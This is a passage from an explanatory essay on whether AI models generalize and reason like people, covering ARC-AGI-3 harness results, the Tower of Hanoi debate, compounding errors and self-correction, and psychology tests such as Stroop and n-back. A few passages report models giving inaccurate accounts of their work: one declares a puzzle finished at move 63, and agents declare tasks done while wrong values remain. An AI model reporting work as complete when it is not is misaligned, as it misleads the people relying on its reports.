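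The comparison counts only actions, so it leaves out cost. The run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

Astra's notes contain the kind of summary that GPT-5.5 had failed to produce. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction. Other notes listed its next moves in exact order. When ARC Prize separately let Astra run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that predicted how guards would move through a maze. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together.

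With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, eight times the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. Many reports instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that those two scores came from different harnesses.

Even that comparison may not be exact, because the standard harness seems to have changed. In July it dropped old messages, including any notes in them, when the record grew too long. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes a harness that carries the model's chosen notes "throughout the environment", meaning for the whole game. ARC Prize does not appear to have published what it changed, or when. Some of the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% may therefore come from the model keeping its notes longer.

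### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter, the first model to do so. On the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, or provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Semi-private | 0.18% | – |
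| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that does not list the harness. The table's figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match those models' adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

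The choice of harness also affects which model looks best. The newest models in the table all score within three points of perfect with their own companies' settings, so the test barely distinguishes them. With the standard harness, their scores are more than 30 points apart, and Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard harness now largely tests how well a model decides what to write down, which is a useful skill but a different one from learning the rules of a game.

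Entrants in ARC Prize's competition had to build systems that run offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Many entrants also worked on their systems' memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the context window is full and a new one begins. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics processor for nine hours.

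Frieder did not train the model on the test games but did design the system for this benchmark, so under Chollet's rule the system's score could not count as a test of the model alone. The files were also only one of many design and training choices that Frieder credits for the result.

### Whether models generalize worse than people

Generalizing means doing well on tasks that differ from the ones you learned from. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him in her essay for The Yale Review and argues similarly that models are jagged and struggle with tasks too unlike their training data. She says this arguably comes from limits built into language models, which passively predict the next token, while people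 actively seek information. Mitchell also sits on the academic panel that reviews ARC Prize's methods.

In spring 2026, ARC-AGI-3 looked like strong evidence for this view. The games were new, people with no training could finish them, and the best models scored below 1%. The foundation similarly argued in its technical report that models, unlike people, could reason well only in areas they had been trained on.

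OpenAI's experiment weakened that evidence, because some of what looked like poor generalization was caused by deleted reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average tester, and we don't know how GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 would have done with the better settings.

Astra's results are a much more serious problem for the claim. Astra had to explore, guess the goal and revise its theories, which is the sort of active search that Mitchell thinks language models lack. It took fewer actions than the typical successful person. If generalizing means learning the rules of a small, unfamiliar game from limited experience, the best models now do it at least as well as people.

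The games may not have been unfamiliar to Astra. The foundation worries that companies can have models generate and solve millions of similar tasks, and it suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles. As evidence, it notes that Gemini 3's reasoning used the numbers that usually stood for each colour in those puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned them. ARC Prize's account of Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so simple memorisation is unlikely, but practice on many kinds of invented games could still help.

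If Astra did have such practice, its score would be weaker evidence of general ability, though it would still have had to work out each game's rules. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too, but people don't need to play millions of games to become good at new ones. The score counts only actions taken within a game, so it doesn't measure how much experience a model needed beforehand. If Sutskever's claim is about how much training a model needs to acquire an ability, these results provide almost no evidence for or against it.

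Mitchell's point about jaggedness is also better supported. GPT-6 Astra is the same model that solved only 27.5% of the counting questions in Su and colleagues' picture test. Smaller models show the same unevenness within ARC Prize's own tests. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. A weak harness may explain part of this difference, but ARC Prize does not state which one it used for these models.

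The remaining gap between harnesses is harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra still loses 30 points when it has nothing but its own notes to work from. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general intelligence should solve the games under that condition, but people might lose just as much if they forgot everything after each move except what they had written down. Nobody seems to have tested this, so the 30 points are not yet evidence of a difference between models and people.

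The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize stresses that real life is far more open-ended. It does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas. The first scores will come from models that companies finished before they knew the test's format, so they should be better evidence about generalization than later scores, when the test is familiar.

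## Carrying out a long series of simple moves

A model has to work out the rules of the ARC games, but it knows the rules of the Tower of Hanoi from the start. The difficulty is following them for hundreds of moves. The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The goal is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

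The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The player has to move all the smaller disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

None of these moves requires much thought. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. But long solutions are not easy to carry out, and people make mistakes on them too, for example by losing their place. Nobody seems to have published a human baseline for solutions of several hundred moves. Most people would also have real disks in front of them, while the models in the best-known test had to write out every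 move without a board.

### Apple's result

That test comes from a paper by researchers at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models that write reasoning text, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles. These were the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, one about restacking blocks, and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

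The researchers made each puzzle gradually larger, collected 25 answers from each model at each size, and checked every move with a simulator. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves). The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy was close to zero with a few more. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks and practically none with nine. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning text, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

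### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, and pointed out a plain mistake in River Crossing. Apple's researchers had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and had counted the models' answers as failures.

A later version of the Apple paper leaves these cases out, and Shojaee and colleagues argue there that their conclusion stands because models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model of the time, had little trouble with three pairs when Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave it only solvable versions in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. It did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, yet it reliably solved 100 pairs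 with a boat for four.

The 100-pair version is easier than its size suggests. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Each actor stays with their agent throughout, so the safety rule never matters. The result still shows that the model could keep up a simple pattern for about 200 moves.

Lawsen's objection about output limits holds only for the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, while the models could write at most 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped everything above 12 disks. But the models failed at eight or nine disks, which Lawsen concedes is well below the limit. He suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

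That would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move partway through. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

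Lawsen's last objection was that the models could solve much larger towers if they were allowed to write a program. When he asked for one that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded nearly every time, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself. The programs do show that the models knew a method that works for any number of disks, which makes it hard to blame the failures on not understanding the puzzle, but they don't show that the models could carry out every move themselves.

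*Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (Math Misery?, September 2026) described giving Claude Fable 5.1 a number maze whose solution had to pass through each of 90 hexagons exactly once. The model wrote a C program and returned a valid path. The trial was informal, but it shows that a current model may write code to solve a long puzzle when nobody forbids it.

The criticism therefore does not overturn Apple's basic finding that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions. The broader claim about reasoning does not follow from that finding. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar sharp drops on nine puzzles with newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Nobody seems to have published Tower of Hanoi scores for the models released in autumn 2026.

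### How small errors add up

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while a sudden collapse suggests that it relies on shortcuts. Simple arithmetic shows why this doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. Its chance of a perfect solution is then

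P(all correct) = p<sup>2<sup>n</sup> − 1</sup>

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves of a ten-disk solution without error about 36% of the time (0.999<sup>1023</sup> ≈ 0.36). The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
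| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% at eight disks would fall to about 3% at nine (0.182² ≈ 0.033) even if it made each move with the same accuracy. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability. Utsho and colleagues give essentially the same formula and note that it produces a sharp collapse, so we can't tell from the collapse whether a model follows an algorithm.

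A constant error rate does not fully explain these failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the number of disks would not affect how far the model typically gets before its first error. Random sampling does not fully explain the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it did slightly worse, failing at eight disks instead of nine.

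### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a model could fail because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where only the second kind of failure is possible. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct total is 12 after "apple" and −18 after "chair" is added.

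Almost all the models got the first step right. But without writing out their reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

The title refers to a consequence of the same arithmetic as in the table. If errors are independent, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate s is about

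H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At the same odds, it could complete 693 steps with 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 with 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the model can complete ten times as long.

In practice the models' accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update separately, so a model that added the next number correctly to a wrong total still got credit. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, so some of the drop comes from the length of the text. But accuracy fell further as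 the share of wrong answers rose. A model's earlier errors therefore make later ones more likely, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models lost much less accuracy as the series got longer. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. One plausible reason is that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that in other tasks, more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated mistakes already in the context. Seeing earlier answers also made the models more confident, whether or not those answers were right.

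The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: training for reasoning rewards right answers instead of likely continuations, and the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Deleting earlier reasoning hurt performance in the ARC games, where a player has to build on past discoveries, but this task is a running sum, which needs only the last total.

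Reasoning also let models do far more steps at once. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning text, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, it would finish a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about 90% of the time, although keeping track of disks may be harder than adding numbers.

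The content of each step matters as well as the number of steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a written counter correct when each turn only added one, whereas the running sum required a lookup and a two-digit addition each turn. With harder steps, even recent models get worse quickly as the sequence gets longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The decline was smaller when the model ran in OpenAI's coding harness.

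It is harder to say how often self-conditioning affects real work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They admit that this is subjective, because it is often unclear which step was wrong in a realistic task. They also say that people, by contrast, usually get better at a task with practice. That may be true, but people keeping a running total in their heads for 100 turns could well get worse, and the study gives no human baseline.

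### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

A model can also be very accurate over a long series of moves without having learned the rule that produces them. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) showed this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid.

Bhatia wrote each solution as a string of tokens. The first 16 tokens gave the starting board, the next ones gave the tile that moved at each step, and a full stop marked the end. A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million randomly chosen boards in this format. Bhatia then trained a small GPT, a model of the same general design as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token in these solutions. It was trained on no other text.

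The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. It played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of them and found a different route on the other two. Memorisation can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the training data covered about 0.00001% of them.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move away from being solved. The model made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It failed in much the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

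This happened because Bhatia trained the model on random boards, which are almost always thoroughly scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none that close. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect at the difficulty levels common in training and dropped steeply on easier boards.

However, the model had in a sense seen nearly solved boards a million times, because every solution passes through one just before the last move. It made that last move correctly in almost every test, but it had never seen such a board written out at the start. A person who knows the puzzle chooses a move by looking at the tiles, regardless of how they got there. The model had instead learned to continue the teacher's solutions from typical starting boards, which gives the same moves as the real rule almost everywhere.

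Similarly, GPT-4 can decode common ciphers but not rare ones. Shojaee and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 in River Crossing. They suggested that solutions to River Crossing with more than a few pairs are probably scarce on the web. Bhatia's experiment is useful because we know exactly what was in the training data, which nobody outside the company can check for a commercial model.

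Bhatia's result is weaker evidence about how commercial models behave today. Companies train those models on far more varied text and reward them for right answers, while Bhatia's model only imitated one teacher. Adding easy boards to the training data might well fix this failure. But someone would first have to think of testing an easy board, and nobody could tell from a score of 99.9% on random boards that this test was needed.

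### What checking each step changes

The 36% figure assumes that nobody corrects errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) added error correction and solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

The system asks the model for one move per call. Each call starts with a fresh context window that contains the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system asks the model the same question several times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It also discards replies that are very long or in the wrong format, because they contained errors more often.

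If a single reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>)

where k is the required lead. At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of two votes reduces the chance of a wrong move from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Ten disks would then come out right 99.9% of the time instead of 36%. With 20 disks a lead of two would succeed only about 35% of the time, but a lead of three brings the figure back to 99.9%. The price is at least three calls for every move, or more than three million in total.

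The formula also requires errors to be independent, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. Voting may have hardly helped in Sinha and colleagues' running sums because the model saw its own earlier answers on every turn, so its replies could all be wrong for the same reason.

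Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their result shows only that a model can carry out a known method. The models in Apple's test also received an algorithm and still failed, but that algorithm was recursive. It solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it, so a model has to remember which copy it is working on. The models also had to write the whole solution in a single response. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate for a single move did not rise with the number of disks, which suggests that the long, unchecked output was a major cause of the failures in Apple's test.

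A simpler check would be a program that rejects illegal moves. It would have caught an error in *BeyondBench* (2025), where the small model Qwen3-4B solved a seven-disk tower correctly up to move 22 and then put disk 5 on the smaller disk 3. The model continued for another 40 moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although seven disks need at least 127 moves. The program would not catch legal moves that make no progress. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns, the pair usually kept to the rules but went back and forth without finishing.

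Asking the model to check its own work is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total on every turn. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their performance then dropped more sharply. The Qwen3 models with reasoning barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably raise accuracy and can lower it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore recommends counting both the errors a check fixes and the correct answers it makes wrong.

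Once a check has found an error, the record of earlier steps also needs careful handling. Sinha and colleagues got better results by showing models only the most recent turns, which removed old mistakes from the context. This is safe when a mistake exists only in the text, but if an agent has booked the wrong venue or made a wrong change to a database, deleting the record does not undo the action.

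Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested agents that fill in a plan, such as a week of meals, one slot at a time. After an agent entered a wrong value, they stopped the run, edited its record and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When they added a truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few slots ended up right, compared with 51% for a note without content. Rewriting the record as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, probably because the record no longer showed that there was an error to fix.

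Such errors also occur without any editing. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs where an agent declared the task finished, a wrong value remained that the environment had confirmed as successfully entered. Pakhomov and colleagues found these errors because they knew the right values, but a check that only looked for failed steps in the record would have missed them.

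## Passing tests of human attention and memory

Psychologists have measured the limits of human attention and memory for more than a century, and researchers have recently given many of the same tests to language models. A person who wrote out all 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle would get tired and probably lose their place. A model doesn't tire and can take in a whole novel in seconds, so it may seem to lack these limits.

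The best-known limit is the size of working memory, the store in which people hold and manipulate information for a current task. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence and put its capacity at about four items, though one item can be a familiar group, such as the letters "FBI". Attention is also limited, and people usually have to do demanding tasks one at a time. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* notes that people can attend to only a limited set of objects at once, and that fatigue can weaken their control over which objects they attend to.

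People also forget. When Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, relearning a list a day later took him about two thirds of the original time. A person also has only one lifetime of experience to learn from. By a common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

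In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths argues that limits like these explain much of how people think. People have little time, so they have to learn from few examples. Each person has only one brain to compute with, so people break problems into parts and are selective about what they think through. They can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and a culture that accumulates over generations.

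An AI system doesn't face these limits in the same form. A company can train it on more text than anyone could read, add processors, and copy its weights to thousands of machines. Griffiths's argument is therefore a reason to expect people and AI systems to solve the same problem in different ways. Models still have limits, such as a fixed amount of computation for each token. They also learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up habits that come from human limits they don't share.

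### Memory tests with the material in view

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared their scores with published results from people. The models had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion weights, and all but three answered without reasoning text. The study did not include closed models such as Claude. It also did not give the text versions to people, so some of the differences between models and people may come from the change of format.

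One of the tests was digit span, in which the test-taker repeats a row of digits. With nine digits, well beyond what most people can remember, the models were right 75.0% of the time and people 32.7%. When repeating three digits in reverse order, the models were right 61.1% of the time and people 96.1%.

The first result is weak evidence about memory, because the digits stay in the context window and the model only has to copy them. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) used two prompts for this test. One described the task directly, and the other described a person who has to answer after the digits disappear, which is closer to what makes the test hard for people.

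People can easily reverse three digits because they can hold and rearrange them in working memory. The models had all three digits in their input and still often got the order wrong. Size doesn't explain the whole difference, although the average includes some very small models. For the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, reversing the order still lowered scores by about 20 percentage points across all lengths, compared with 5 for people.

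A test with a list of 16 words had a similar result. People recalled 7.2 words in the first round and about 1.5 more in each later round, because they were learning the list. The models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and did not improve. When the test gave hints about the words, the models produced an average of 19 words that were not on the list, compared with one for people, even though the models still had the list in their input.

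The n-back test requires more than copying. In the 2-back version, letters appear one at a time, and the test-taker says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. After G and V, another G is a match. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang report that models' accuracy drops as the distance grows, much as people's does. They suspect the cause is self-attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one.

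In Hou and colleagues' version, both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for lures than for ordinary letters, but this may not mean that they share a limit. The models also reported a match for 32.8% of the ordinary letters that did not match, compared with 7.1% for people. They reported a match only about 5 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, compared with 37 points for people.

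Forgetting can't explain the failures, since all the letters were visible. Larger models did not do better. Only the three models that wrote reasoning text, with just 4, 7 and 14 billion weights, got at least 80% right after adjusting for the different numbers of matches and non-matches. They also told matches from lures better than people did. These models use self-attention too, so self-attention alone does not prevent a model from doing the task. The other models may have failed because they had to compare the right pair of letters without writing anything down, or because they did not understand the task. Hu and Lewis gave the second explanation for some failures in an earlier n-back study.

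### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured print, such as "green" in red, and have to name the colour of the print. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* summarises the finding that a conflicting word slows people down when they name the colour, but a conflicting colour doesn't slow them down when they read the word. The classic explanation is that practice has made reading the stronger habit, so people can name the colour reliably only if they keep that goal active in mind, which psychologists call executive control. According to *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, executive control depends on working memory, because people have to remember what they are trying to do.

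Language models should have the same problem, since they have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan tested this in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of one to 40 words and asked for either the words or their colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) lists the five kinds of material: words that matched their colour, words that did not, a mixture of both, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X.

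*AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, reports that GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five mismatched words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. On the mixed lists, accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly 0%. Dolan gives lower scores for 40 words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude, which probably come from the mixed lists.

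The other conditions rule out some simple explanations. The models named the colours of the X's almost perfectly, so they could distinguish the colours. They could also read long lists, and the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* describes word reading as near-perfect. They failed when a meaningful word suggested a different answer. The short distance in the car wash question suggests a wrong answer in a somewhat similar way.

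Mixed lists may be especially hard because naming the colour and reading the word often give the same answer. Several of the model's own earlier answers then look like word reading, which could make it more likely to keep reading the words instead of naming the colours. This would be self-conditioning, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

Without giving any instructions, Patel and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of ten colour words, each printed in a colour that didn't match the word. The model recognised the Stroop task and tried to name the colours, but still got three of the ten wrong.

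People can keep up high accuracy even on long lists, according to PNAS Nexus. In the human data that Hou and colleagues used, accuracy on single words was 97.6% when word and colour matched and 92.5% when they conflicted. The 54 models in their study had to name a written colour label and ignore the word, and their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. In the nine largest models, however, conflict raised the error rate by only about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for people, and with so few models that difference could be due to chance. So large models can ignore one misleading word about as well as people can, but Patel and colleagues found that models of the time could not keep doing it for 40 words in a row.

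The wording of the prompt also affects the result, so a low score can be partly due to the particular prompt used. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that one model named the ink colour 31.1% of the time when the prompt told it to ignore the written word, and 60.0% of the time with a different wording.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism in these models is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts, which goes further than their results. Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, though he thinks this would be a task-specific skill, whereas human control is general. He may be right, but a Stroop test can't establish this, because a model with either kind of control could pass. PNAS Nexus reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and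 Gemini 2.5, all released in 2025. GPT-6 and Claude Fable do not seem to have been tested.

Some models occasionally wrote a program to analyse the image, and when they did, they usually solved the task perfectly. Patel doesn't count this, since people could also cheat by blurring their vision until they can't read the words. He is right that using a program doesn't show whether a model can suppress a habit. But in practice the failure is easy to fix if the model has the tool and uses it, which the models in the study did inconsistently.

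### Outdated values

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Someone asked to recall the latest reading should say 125, but might give one of the earlier readings instead. Psychologists call this kind of error proactive interference, and people who are more prone to it tend to have a smaller working memory.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models with a much longer record of the same kind. It had 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, and each category received a new word between 3 and 400 times. The updates were in random order, so the entry for tools might change from "plunger" to "ruler" to "hammer", with updates for other categories in between. At the end, the model had to give the latest word for every category. With 400 updates per category, the record had 18,400 entries, of which 46 were correct answers.

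Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates per category)

Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, and going from 3 to 400 updates is about seven doublings. With 3 updates, the medium-sized and large models were perfect. At 400, the large ones were still fairly accurate, but all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to 0%. Most wrong answers were earlier words from the right category rather than the latest one.

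Longer records contain more text as well as more outdated words, so Wang and Sun also ran a version with records of constant length. Accuracy still fell as the number of outdated words rose. Models with more weights resisted interference better, but context window size had no significant effect. Telling the models to forget the earlier entries, or marking most of them as outdated, helped only a little.

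These results matter for claims about long contexts. A common test of whether a model can use its whole context window hides one fact in a mass of unrelated text, which mainly tests search. Wang and Sun argue that newer tests, such as OpenAI's MRCR, include similar-looking facts but get harder mostly by adding text, so they don't separate the effect of similar facts from the effect of length. Both effects appear to be real. In Sinha and colleagues' running sums, accuracy fell over 100 turns even when all the earlier answers were correct. But a model could do well on a long report that gives each figure once and badly on a shorter file that contains six drafts of the same budget.

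Wang and Sun contrast their models with people, whose errors level off after a certain amount of interference. They cite Oberauer and Vockenberg, who explain this by people's ability to detach an old value from its cue before storing a new one. The contrast is less clear than it looks, because human working memory holds about four items, so nobody can keep track of 46 categories in their head. A person would need the record on paper, and could then read it backwards from the end until every category had turned up once. That would be slow but not difficult, and a model with the same record in its context window ought to be able to do it too.

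Having a model write out its reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. Wang and Sun included reasoning models in their comparison, and they cite OpenAI's finding that such models do not do much better when a text contains many similar items. A program can solve the problem completely by storing one word per category and overwriting it with each update. Many real records, such as hospital readings or stock levels, are already in databases that can do this, so a model often does not need to read the whole history to find the latest value.

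### A number that nobody wrote down

In all of these tests, the information is in the text. People can also keep in mind something they have not said. If a friend asks you to think of a number between 1 and 10, you can pick one and answer questions about it without revealing it.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), originally titled *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues tested whether models can keep a number in mind without stating it. They told 17 models to think of a number without revealing it, and the conversation continued with a reply confirming that the model had done so. They then asked about a single number, for example "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations.

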